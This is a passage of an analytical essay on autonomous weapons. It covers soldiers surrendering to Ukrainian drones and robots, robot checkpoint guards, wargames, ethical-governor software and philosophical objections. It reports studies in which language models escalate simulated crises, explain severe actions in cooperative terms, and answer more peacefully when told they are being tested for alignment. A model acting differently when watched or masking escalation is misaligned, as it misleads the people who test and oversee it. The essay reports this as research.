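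Sparrow's point about perception is dated. He wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving machine in natural light, but armed forces now have networks that pick out soldiers and weapons in live sensor feeds. His points about context and perfidy are less dated. In the 2026 test of everyday social scenes, the best model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, even though nobody in the scenes was trying to deceive it.

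### Surrendering to a drone

Ukraine has the richest record of surrenders through machines. Its "I Want to Live" project invites Russian soldiers to arrange their surrender by telephone or online. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), by two American majors who teach military law, describes the procedure in the project's instructional video:

1. The soldier contacts the project and receives detailed instructions.
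2. He goes to an agreed place, where a small drone meets him.
3. He keeps the drone in sight and raises both hands.
4. The operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has understood.
5. The soldier follows the drone until he reaches Ukrainian troops.

A person flies the drone, watches the soldier and responds to him. Because of the hotline, the operator also knows in advance that someone is coming, and the soldier knows what the drone's movements mean. According to Articles of War, the defence ministry reported 1.2 million inquiries in the project's first months, but a video it posted in November 2022 confirmed only one surrender to a drone. An inquiry is very weak evidence that a soldier surrendered.

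Other surrenders have involved less preparation. Antena 3's *„Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre”. Rușii se predau pe capete*, a Romanian summary of a Business Insider report, describes Russians holding up written messages to drones' cameras or following instructions that Ukrainian drones dropped or broadcast.

### Surrendering to a ground robot

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian troops had surrendered to ground robots for the first time in history (Hubina, 2025). According to the brigade, exploding drones and ground robots had struck Russian fortifications in Kharkiv region, and the survivors gave up as another robot approached a wrecked dugout (Hubina, 2025; Kyiv Independent, 2025). Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* adds that they had written on cardboard that they wanted to surrender, and that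 the Ukrainians saw the sign through a drone. Aerial drones then guided two men to Ukrainian lines, where troops took them into custody.

B1 TV's *Războiul viitorului. Doi soldați ruși s-au predat unor roboți ucraineni*, which summarises CNN, reports that the machines' operator was several kilometres from the front. It also quotes a Ukrainian commander who says that his side took the position without firing a shot. That is hard to reconcile with the brigade's own account, which includes the use of explosives, unless he meant only gunfire.

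The Russians showed their sign to a camera, people on the other side read it, and presumably a person decided not to detonate the robot. DroneXL (2026) reports that an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute presented this as a surrender to machines and not to humans. That description is misleading. An AI system could also read the sign, but a weapon with a fixed target profile would have spared the men only if its designers had programmed it to treat a cardboard sign as a surrender.

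A second well-known case comes from a video published in January 2026. Enikos' *Ρώσοι στρατιώτες παραδίδονται σε ουκρανικό ρομπότ στο πεδίο της μάχης* describes three Russians, one covered in blood, who walk towards an armed robot with their hands raised and then lie down in the snow. Adevărul's *Trei soldați ruși s-au predat în fața unui robot de luptă ucrainean* reports that drones had attacked the men beforehand and that they were then escorted to Ukrainian positions. Neither outlet reports how the men received their instructions. The robot, a Droid TW-7.62 with a machine gun, uses AI to help detect targets, but a person controlled it remotely, with surveillance from an aerial drone. According to Antena 3, Oleg Fedorishin, head of research at the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid, suspects that Ukrainian soldiers were also nearby.

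Soldiers certainly heard and accepted the surrender in another capture that winter, although a robot's fire helped frighten the Russians into it. In 24 Канал's *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* (2026), a Ukrainian robot platoon commander describes a search through a settlement in which Russians fatally wounded a Ukrainian scout. The scouts pulled back, and drones and a robot with a heavy machine gun attacked for five to seven minutes. The Russians then shouted that they wanted to surrender to scouts who had stayed close enough to talk to them, and the Ukrainians took four or five prisoners.

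The largest claim concerns Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counter-offensive that ended in October 2026. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report Kyiv's claim that the operation used robots dropped behind enemy lines and led to the capture of more than 250 Russians. It would be wrong to count all of them as surrendering to a robot. The Straits Times' *Operation Vivaldi* describes remotely controlled ground vehicles working alongside assault troops. In a video, some prisoners gave hunger as a reason for surrendering and said they had eaten bark and grass, though Walsroder Zeitung's *„Trojanische“ Panzer und Kampfroboter zwingen russische Soldaten zur Kapitulation* (2026) says the video cannot be independently verified.

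In these cases people controlled the machines remotely or heard the surrender themselves. The cases are good evidence that soldiers can surrender through a machine, and that they will trust one with their lives when the alternative is worse, but they don't show that a machine can judge a surrender. Surrendering to a weapon without an operator would be very different. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* cites a Ukrainian radio expert who says that Russia now uses exploding drones that find and strike targets by themselves.

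A human operator does not guarantee mercy either. A writer for SOFREP admired a video of Russians following a drone with their hands up, but he had also seen many clips of drones dropping grenades on wounded, unarmed men, and he considered the surrender an outlier. Online videos are a poor sample of a war, but they show that some operators attack men they can see are helpless.

### False surrenders

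Fake surrenders endanger people who are really surrendering. Jasutis and colleagues write that in Iraq in 2003, fighters pretended to give up and then opened fire on approaching Marines, after which American soldiers became far more likely to shoot anyone who surrendered in the wrong way. In 2001, the head of Sri Lanka's army said that few of his soldiers would risk capturing a Tamil Tiger, because the Tigers hid suicide bombers among surrendering men.

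A robot's clearest advantage in accepting a surrender is that it is expendable. Fedorishin points out that if a prisoner sets off a grenade beside it, the worst result is a wrecked machine. An operator who is in no danger can wait, look again and give a man the benefit of the doubt. A sentry at a checkpoint risks her life by waiting, but a remotely controlled robot can take her place. An autonomous weapon would be just as expendable, so its designers could program it to hold fire in doubtful cases. They would be less willing to do so if it were protecting soldiers a few metres behind it.

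### Wounded men and prisoners

The law does not require an unconscious man, who cannot raise his hands, to signal surrender. Case Matrix Network quotes the lawyer Michael Cottier, who argues that no particular signal is necessary when it is obvious to the attackers that a person is out of the fight. A machine that looked only for signals of surrender would miss people whom the law protects. It would also need to recognise injury, which is difficult because a man lying still beside a rifle may be dying, asleep or taking aim. Many wounded men can still move, but perhaps not well enough to lift both arms or follow a drone across a field.

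Somebody also has to take charge of the prisoners. According to Articles of War, American helicopter pilots in Iraq killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that nobody on the ground can surrender to an aircraft. The two majors reject such a strict rule. They think a Ukrainian drone operator has enough control over a man who follows his directions to count as his captor, much like a lone infantryman who goes out to meet a group of Russians and leads them back. From then on Ukraine has to protect the man, feed him and treat his wounds. A drone can do little of this, and its operator must also stop other Ukrainian units from attacking a uniformed Russian walking towards them. If those units used autonomous weapons, telling the soldiers nearby would not be enough.

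Sparrow points out that soldiers who surrender to a machine that cannot hold them may, after a reasonable time, be entitled to rejoin the fight if no troops are close enough to collect them. Their enemy might then suspect that every surrender to a machine is a trick. Jasutis and colleagues say that captors who cannot guard or evacuate their prisoners must release them unharmed, even if the prisoners are likely to return to their own side. A commander who sends machines far ahead of his infantry will face this problem more often, and may be tempted to avoid it by not programming the machines to accept surrenders.

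### Would a standard signal or a ban solve it?

The Ukrainian procedure is already a kind of standard signal, and it works because both sides learn it beforehand. Armies could agree on something simpler, for instance that every autonomous weapon must hold fire on anyone who raises two empty hands. Unlike Sparrow's beacon, this would need no equipment and would not have to replace other signals. But anyone could stop the weapon by raising his hands, and some would pick up their rifles again afterwards. An army could probably accept that where only machines were at risk. The rule would not protect the unconscious, and it would protect others only if the machine could see their hands.

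A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go further. ICRAC (2018), a committee of experts that campaigns for robot arms control, proposed never permitting autonomous attacks on human targets. Under such a rule, no machine would have to determine whether an infantryman was surrendering, wounded or pretending. Machines could still attack tanks and ships, which have people inside them. A machine trained to recognise an open hatch and a reversed turret as signs of surrender could spare a crew that gave up in the usual way, but a crew too badly hurt to open the hatches would have no way to stop it.

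## Can machines calm a confrontation?

Most tense encounters at checkpoints end without a shot or a surrender, because the driver brakes or the crowd drifts home. Soldiers can make this more likely by waiting, explaining themselves and visibly holding back, as Hughes's men did when they knelt at Najaf. A robot could hold back longer than soldiers could, because no soldier dies if someone destroys it. But it might have trouble calming people who can see that the army has sent a machine and kept its soldiers away.

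### A guard with nothing to lose

Arkin's best argument for armed robots is that they do not need to defend themselves. A sentry who waits to be sure about a driver risks her life, but a robot can let the car come closer, try another kind of warning, drive up to look through the windscreen, and shoot only after somebody has attacked it. If the driver is a bomber, the army loses a machine. In the Carnegie Council talk *Wired for War* (2009), the defence analyst P. W. Singer describes a unit commander in Iraq who lost a bomb-disposal robot and whose one consolation was that he did not have to write to its mother.

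A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the person approaching is an attacker with probability *p*. Shooting a harmless person does harm *H*, and waiting does harm *L* if the person is an attacker. On average, shooting does less harm than waiting only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *L*). The invented cases below measure harm in lives, with *H* set at one and the robot worth a hundredth of a life.

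| What an attacker would destroy if the guard waited | *L* | Shooting does less harm if the chance of an attacker is above |
|---|---|---|
| Four soldiers | 4 | 20% |
| A robot on its own | 0.01 | 99% |
| A robot and the four soldiers beside it | about 4 | 20% |
| A robot and twenty shoppers behind it | about 20 | 5% |

In the earlier checkpoint example, a person who had set off the alarm and then ignored a warning had a 46 per cent chance of being an attacker. Under the formula, the four soldiers would shoot him, while the robot on its own would keep waiting. The robot's advantage therefore depends on who is standing near it. Armies usually post guards to protect people, and a robot at the gate of a barracks or a market has about as much reason to shoot early as a soldier would. The formula should not be used as a rule for shooting, because a 5 per cent suspicion falls far short of what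 the law requires. It also assumes that an attacker always succeeds if the guard waits.

A robot's value also affects how willing an army is to lose it. An army with thousands of cheap robots can accept losing one at every checkpoint, while an army with three expensive ones may program them to protect themselves. The enemy may also want the robot. Singer mentions an American one that the other side captured, refitted and sent back as a moving bomb. If a crowd learned that an armed robot would never shoot first, someone could cover its cameras with a blanket and take its machine gun. A commander who wants to prevent that will be tempted to let the robot shoot earlier, which would remove much of the advantage Arkin claims for it.

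Waiting for the attacker to strike first also works better against gunmen than car bombers. A robot may survive a gunman's first burst with only minor damage, but a car bomb would destroy it before it could fire back.

None of this requires an autonomous weapon. A remotely controlled robot is just as expendable, and an unarmed one can do most of the waiting and warning. If a squad placed a robot with a loudspeaker and a lamp a hundred metres ahead of the barrier, a driver doing 50 kilometres an hour would get his first warning about seven seconds sooner. An autonomous gun has one advantage over a remotely controlled one, which is that no operator can lose his temper and fire it. Otherwise, Arkin's argument is a better reason to put a machine in front of the soldiers than to let it decide when to shoot.

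### "Treads on the ground"

In June 2007 the US Army sent three small robots armed with machine guns to Iraq. It halted the trial before any of them had fired a shot, and never publicly explained why. Lisa Shay, an Army lieutenant colonel studying at the Naval War College, thought the Army was right to stop. In *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), she advised commanders not to use armed ground robots in Iraq or Afghanistan. She was writing about remotely controlled robots, where a soldier still decides whether to shoot, so her objections do not depend on machines having poor judgement.

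Her legal argument is that soldiers would make more mistakes. An operator has to judge a stranger through a camera and a microphone, and the camera's view is narrower and blurrier than his own. In 2010, an operator in a town also had to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot, because concrete and steel blocked the radio signal. He therefore had to watch a screen while worrying about his own safety.

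In counterinsurgency, an army tries to win people away from the insurgents living among them, which often means using less force and accepting more risk, according to the Army's own manual. Shay thought residents would take armed robots as a sign that the Americans would sooner let innocent people die than risk their own troops. She pointed out that General David Petraeus, who then commanded the forces in Afghanistan, had told soldiers to take off their sunglasses when they met residents, so as to be less intimidating. A tracked robot with a machine gun would presumably intimidate residents more than sunglasses would.

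Shay's remaining argument is about the military profession. Society allows soldiers to inflict harm, and in return they accept the risk of suffering it. She was troubled by officers in the Balkans who told their men every day that nothing there was worth one of them dying for. She also cited the troops who admitted in the MHAT-IV survey that they had mistreated civilians. She thought that giving such troops a way to do harm from a distance would make it easier for them to do more of it.

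Arkin drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same survey and argued for building robots that behave better than soldiers. His view is partly compatible with Shay's, because he wanted to take some decisions away from angry soldiers, while she feared leaving those decisions with them and removing the danger they faced. Her objection therefore applies more to remote control than to autonomy. It is also a prediction, because a soldier behind a screen may care less about the people on it but also has less to fear from them, and the survey did not test which effect is larger.

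Supporters of armed ground robots compared them with the Predator, a remotely flown aircraft that was already firing missiles at suspected militants. Shay replied that the Predator could reach places that had no American troops and where sending them would alert the target or amount to an invasion. It could also circle until the target had moved away from other people. A ground robot offered neither advantage, because its operator was already close enough to use his own rifle and could approach more quietly than the robot. She also disputed the claim that robots save money, since each one needed its own operator.

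Some of this is out of date. In Ukraine, operators several kilometres away now send ground robots against positions that infantry would otherwise have to storm, so these robots are more like the Predator than they used to be. The argument about winning over residents still applies at a checkpoint or on a patrol in a town, where most of the people who meet the robot are civilians, but it hardly applies to a trench full of enemy soldiers.

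### The message and the audience

Singer (2009), in the opinion article *Wired for War*, contrasted the message that Americans thought they were sending by fighting with machines with the one that others received. A senior State Department official told him that using machines played to America's strength because its technology scared people. A leading newspaper editor in Lebanon said the machines showed that Americans and Israelis were cowards who "don't want to fight us like real men", and concluded that killing a few of their soldiers would defeat them. If many people agreed with the editor, robots meant to keep soldiers safe would give an enemy a reason to hunt for soldiers.

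The editor was only one person, though, and he was talking about aircraft. According to the Carnegie Council talk, a drone was flying overhead during the interview. People who live under armed drones may feel very differently about a machine that stops them at a gate and asks where they are going.

Some experiments have tested how people respond to robot guards, but none took place in a war. Inbar and Meyer (2022) studied robots for peacekeeping and policing, whose typical user is a bystander with little or no control over the robot who still needs some idea of what it will do next. In four experiments, they showed people still images or animations of a robot or human guard checking who may enter a place. The guard was more polite in some versions than in others. Politeness strongly affected people's impressions, and *Politeness Counts* reports no differences between responses to the robot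 and to the human guard.

This is mildly encouraging for the use of robots, because engineers can make a robot equally polite at any hour. But the participants were looking at pictures of somebody else's encounter and had nothing to fear from the guard. A tired driver who doesn't share the robot's language and sees its gun turn towards him may react differently.

Politeness may also be easier for a machine than earning a crowd's trust. Hughes's soldiers made themselves easier to attack when they knelt, and that gave the crowd some reason to believe them. A robot can lower its gun too, but it risks nothing and can raise the gun again in an instant, so a suspicious crowd has less reason to believe the gesture. Krulak gave a similar job to a respected local man with a bullhorn, who posed no threat and whom the crowd had reason to trust.

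A robot could still carry a trusted person's voice. It could stand unarmed at the barrier while a soldier or a local mediator speaks through it from behind a wall. That would keep the people on the soldiers' side safe and give the driver a person to argue with. It would not fully answer Shay's objection, because the army would still not share the risk.

### What happened in RAND's wargame

Armed forces can also provoke and reassure each other. Ships shadow one another and aircraft fly close, as each side tries to look determined without starting a war. In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In it, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues used a wargame to explore how autonomous weapons might affect such a standoff.

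Wong describes the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). It was set in a future in which China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had autonomous systems and artificial intelligence. The human players could change how much they left to their machines, and they used these settings to show resolve, a little as a sentry raises her rifle so that the driver can see it.

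The fighting escalated until people died, although the researchers had wondered whether robots might only destroy each other while nobody much cared. Wong says that after the first deaths "it was a different game". The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A player who hands over control to look determined also leaves himself less time to change his mind.

In RAND's game, crewed ships and aircraft seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an enemy who attacks them has to kill somebody. But replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally, which is some evidence against Shay's view of what using robots signals. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to calm things down. This is the researchers' judgement, which one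 game with one set of players cannot establish. The game is more useful for showing how an accident might happen than for estimating how likely one is.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let researchers run a crisis hundreds of times. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, which makes 150 simulations. In the neutral scenario, which began with no attack, these were the shares of all actions:

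| Model | Violent, not nuclear | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% |

GPT-4-Base lacked the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its output once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The gap between it and the ordinary GPT-4 suggests that training can remove much of a model's aggression. But escalation did not fall significantly over the fortnight for any of the five models in any scenario, and in some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the escalation score jumped by more than half in a single turn. All five models are now obsolete. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

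Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when random accidents in the game made its moves more extreme than the ones it had chosen.

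The more worrying result for anyone hoping that machines will calm a confrontation is that no model ever chose to give ground, although the menu had eight ways of doing so, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest thing they did was return to the starting position, in about 7 per cent of their choices. When threatened, they escalated more often than they retreated.

GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons far more often under time pressure, in all of its games with a deadline compared with 17 per cent of those without one. The games with deadlines had different plots too, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

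### Are people any calmer?

These rates mean little without a human comparison, and *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) provides the best one. In a two-move game, 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, 80 times for each version of the set-up. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9.

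One of the differences favours the machines. On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to recommend "Hold fire unless fired upon", which is Arkin's idea of shooting second applied to a fleet. But when the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, with protecting American lives at the top, GPT-4 and GPT-4o recommended this rule less often, and GPT-3.5 more often chose to fire at Chinese vessels. Having people to protect somewhat reduced the models' restraint, much as it does in the calculation about the robot and the shoppers.

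The models were also more likely to turn aggressive after a de-escalatory first move. The experts did so 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the difference between the experts and GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. The models also had instructions to imitate a team of people, so the study partly measures how they simulate experts. The simulation was poor in at least one way, because it made no significant difference whether the briefing described the players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

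Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six newer models the same briefings and choices as groups of American business and policy students in four crisis exercises. In the first round the models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Every model chose significantly more severe actions than before, and the students escalated too. Throughout, the models explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, so a commander who read only the explanations might not notice how much more severe the actions had become.

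It is also unclear how much of the escalation comes from the models. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot separate the effect of the goal from other features of their game. Still, their result is a reason to be careful about calling a model warlike when its instructions may have rewarded winning.

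Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, had 20 models rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, and collected 12,800 answers. The average was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with an extra sentence stating that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, and it fell for all 20 models. An army that tests its machines openly may therefore see more restraint in the tests than in the field.

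Models also give inconsistent answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. It asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. In crises that could escalate, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models, and the great majority of GLM's were only threats. These percentages cannot be compared with Rivera's or Payne's to see whether models are becoming more peaceful, because the benchmark counts answers, while the other two studies count actions and games.

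### From the war room to the checkpoint

A model that mishandles a nuclear crisis might still do well at a roadblock. In most of these games the other side really is a rival, and a leader who gives way may lose territory. At a checkpoint nearly everyone is harmless, and the usual danger is a misunderstanding that a clearer signal would fix. The models in the games also read a written description of events and choose a policy for a country, while a sentry watches a car and chooses what to do in the next three seconds.

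A robot guard would not need a language model to decide when to shoot, either. Its designers could give it a fixed rule, such as never firing before somebody attacks it or the people near it. A robot following such a rule would not escalate to win or to protect its reputation, so it would avoid most of what went wrong in the simulated crises. But it also could not detect that a crowd had misunderstood something. A designer who wanted the robot to explain itself, answer a driver's question or choose a better warning would probably use a language model, which would make the simulations more relevant.

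The findings on consistency and wording seem to carry over best. A guard that treats the same approaching car differently from one run to the next would be hard to test and hard for drivers to predict. A car that keeps rolling towards the barrier also creates a kind of deadline, but Payne's deadlines came at the end of long contests, so the comparison may not hold. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports that ordinary commercial models tended to endanger civilians in simulated conflicts by choosing civilian targets or targets with both civilian and military uses. The extent depended mainly on the model, so an army's choice of model also affects how much danger civilians will face.

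The study closest to a real checkpoint is a simulation, *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers connected small language models to simulated drones and ground robots around a guarded checkpoint. When an unknown vehicle approached, the software looked up the relevant rules and chose a response. It could send a ground unit to check who was inside, or tell the occupants to stop or leave. The same model then checked the decision against the rules before anything moved. The best of the four models, Gemma-2B, succeeded every time and took 4.17 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

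In that time a car doing 50 kilometres an hour covers about 58 metres. Faster hardware would shorten the delay. But the simulated vehicle contained nobody who could be frightened, confused or angry, so the experiment tested whether the software followed its orders, not whether it could calm anyone. Researchers could test its ability to calm people at a mock checkpoint by randomly assigning upset and confused role players to a soldier, a robot with a soldier's voice or a robot on its own, and counting how many encounters each ended without force.

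## Would delegation be wrong even if the machine judged as well?

Suppose an army runs all of these trials and the machine does as well as a trained sentry. It picks out attackers as reliably, accepts surrenders, and calms as many frightened drivers. Most objections to autonomous weapons are about mistakes, so they would lose their force. Some philosophers and lawyers think it would still be wrong to let the machine decide whom to kill. Others doubt that a machine could ever reach that standard, because they think engineers cannot build moral judgement, which they have been trying to do for about twenty years.

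### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, who argued that robots could behave better than soldiers, also designed software to make them do so. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine from running too fast. He and two colleagues built a prototype for a simulated drone. One part of the drone's software finds targets and proposes attacks. The governor sits between that part and the weapons. It can block an attack or change how the drone carries it out, but it cannot start one.

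The governor works from a list of constraints written in formal logic. One of them forbids an attack if the drone has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Constraints that come from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Rules for a particular mission go into short-term memory. When the drone proposes an attack, the software takes these steps:

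1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks).
2. It checks the prohibitions. If even one applies, it blocks the attack and reports which one.
3. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as a mission rule that enemy convoys must be engaged. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
4. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for a release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If the harm is still too great, it tries a weaker weapon.
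5. It allows the attack only if it finds a combination whose expected harm is acceptable for a target of that importance.

The last step turns the legal rule of proportionality into a table. The table allows no collateral damage for the least important of five grades of target and a high level for the most important. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration.

In one simulated mission, enemy fighters gather for a funeral inside the kill zone. The governor blocks the drone's proposed attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy has stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, though it may kill the people in the taxi.

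Most people would probably want the drone to hold fire at the funeral, but the rule that stopped it protects the graves rather than the mourners. It would not have applied if the fighters had buried their friend in an open field. The simulation also gave the software correct identifications, so it tested how the software used them but not whether a drone could make them itself.

The second and third steps leave no room for discretion, because every attack is either forbidden or required. A soldier can also face an attack that the rules allow but do not require. The governor is stricter than the law in one respect, since it never attacks merely because an attack is allowed. But whoever wrote the rule about convoys has already decided whether the drone will attack each convoy it meets.

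Communications of the ACM traces the project to a proposal Arkin made to the US Army in 2006, and reports that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use the system. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls parts of Arkin's design dated but defends his main point, that a machine only has to be morally better than the average soldier, not perfect.

### Putting a number on ethics

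To know whether a machine is better than the average soldier, an army has to measure how ethically the machine behaves. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced that six companies and the University of New South Wales would work on this in a programme called ASIMOV. The contractors are to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a system is to handle it. They are not building weapons. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

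Research involving two of the contractors shows why he was cautious. One of them, Kitware, worked with the University of Pennsylvania and others on a test for autonomous systems. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulated drone searching for objects such as a mobile radar. The test starts from five principles, including that a system should be reliable and governable, and breaks them down into 135 things a simulator can record. Each has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which for detecting a vehicle depends on the time of day, the rain, the fog and the drone's altitude.

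When a drone succeeds at a task, its score is that task's difficulty rating. Its score for a group of tasks is the lowest rating among its successes, and its confidence figure is the share of tasks at which it succeeded. In the researchers' worked example, a drone first succeeds at tasks rated 30, 50 and 80, so it scores 30 with full confidence. On the next run it fails the task rated 30 but succeeds at the other two, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to two thirds. The researchers chose this method deliberately and report both figures, but a commander who looked only at the score would wrongly think the drone had improved.

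In this example, "ethical difficulty" is mostly difficulty in seeing. Fog makes a vehicle harder to recognise, which calls for skill, but it has no bearing on whether to spare someone the rules allow the drone to attack. The researchers also vary the number of bystanders, which is closer to a moral problem.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) describes a method for comparing courses of action across far more simulated scenarios than a commander could review. People choose the ethical measures beforehand and pick from a few options at the end. In between, the software weights each measure by how much it varies. If casualties are high in every scenario, they get less weight, because they do not help to tell the options apart. This is a sensible way to rank options, but it leaves out the possibility of refusing them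 all, which a commander might do on seeing that every option would kill a great many people.

### Weights set in advance

David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, is more confident. A commission he chaired in 2014 concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions when fighting on land. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas and based on a talk he gave in June 2026, he says recent advances in AI have changed his mind. He now thinks engineers should be able to train a weapon to act ethically, although this would be much harder for a crowded city than for the open sea.

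Omand describes a decision to attack as a set of trade-offs, such as military effect against civilian harm, or certainty against speed. Commanders would decide how much each consideration counts, and the weapon would apply those weights and record them. If an attack went wrong, the commander who set the weights would answer for it. He thinks the moral reasoning behind such an attack would be easier to inspect than the reasoning behind a soldier's three-second decision under fire.

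A record like this would help investigators. But a trained network does not always behave as its makers intended, so the record would have to show what the weapon actually responded to, as well as the weights it was supposed to apply. The commander would also have to decide beforehand how many civilian deaths a given target is worth, without seeing the people concerned. Such a weapon would apply moral reasoning that people had already done, and Omand doesn't claim that it would be a moral agent.

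### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two objections to autonomous weapons that they meant to hold however good the technology became. The first has a simple structure:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce that judgement to a complete set of rules.
2. Nobody can do this.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

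For the second premise, they draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a code of conduct is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. The funeral in an open field would be such a case for Arkin's governor, and the girl with the goats would be one for a machine programmed to attack enemy scouts.

The first premise is weaker. As John Danaher points out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), engineers who use machine learning need not write down the principles the machine will follow, because it learns from examples. Nobody can write a complete description of how a rifle looks from every angle, yet networks recognise rifles. If moral judgement is similar, McDowell's argument is a reason to train machines instead of programming them with rules. It is a good objection to the governor, but it does not rule out the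 kind of weapon Omand has in mind.

To train a machine by example on moral questions, such as whether Scharre's team should have let the girl go, an army would have to choose whose answers to use. Soldiers face a similar problem, since they learn right and wrong from parents, teachers and officers who do not all agree. A more serious difficulty is that trained networks are least reliable in cases nobody foresaw, which are the cases that concerned McDowell. But this is true of existing networks, and test scores may continue to improve, so it is not the objection Purves and his colleagues wanted, which would apply to every future machine.

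Bellaby's *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021) describes a dilemma for armies. A weapon that learns still works within limits that people set, so those people are responsible for what it does, even though they cannot foresee or control each decision. A machine that could reflect on its instructions and reject them would be more like a moral agent, but too unpredictable to use as a weapon. The second half of the dilemma seems overstated, because armies already rely on soldiers who can reflect on their orders, and require them to refuse some. Armies accept this unpredictability because they have a fair idea of what soldiers will object to, but they have no comparable experience with machines.

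### Killing for the right reasons

The second objection from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser applies even if the machine attacks exactly the people a good soldier would. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group, and who kills only those he may lawfully kill. They also imagine a sociopath who follows every rule although moral reasons mean nothing to him. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war. The philosophers think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, because it never acts on the thought that its target is a person with a life to lose. They see a difference between letting a few sociopaths into an army by accident, as every army does, and sending large numbers of them to fight as a matter of policy.

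They accept that their argument has an awkward consequence for a landmine able to recognise and spare civilians. Such a mine would be open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary one, because it chooses whom to kill. They add that the harm ordinary mines do to civilians might outweigh this objection. They think there is always a reason against letting a machine choose whom to kill, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could override it.

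*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) questions the comparison with soldiers. Real soldiers probably act for the right reasons, but some act from hatred or revenge. On this view, it is better to use a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason than soldiers who might. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the original argument unsound.

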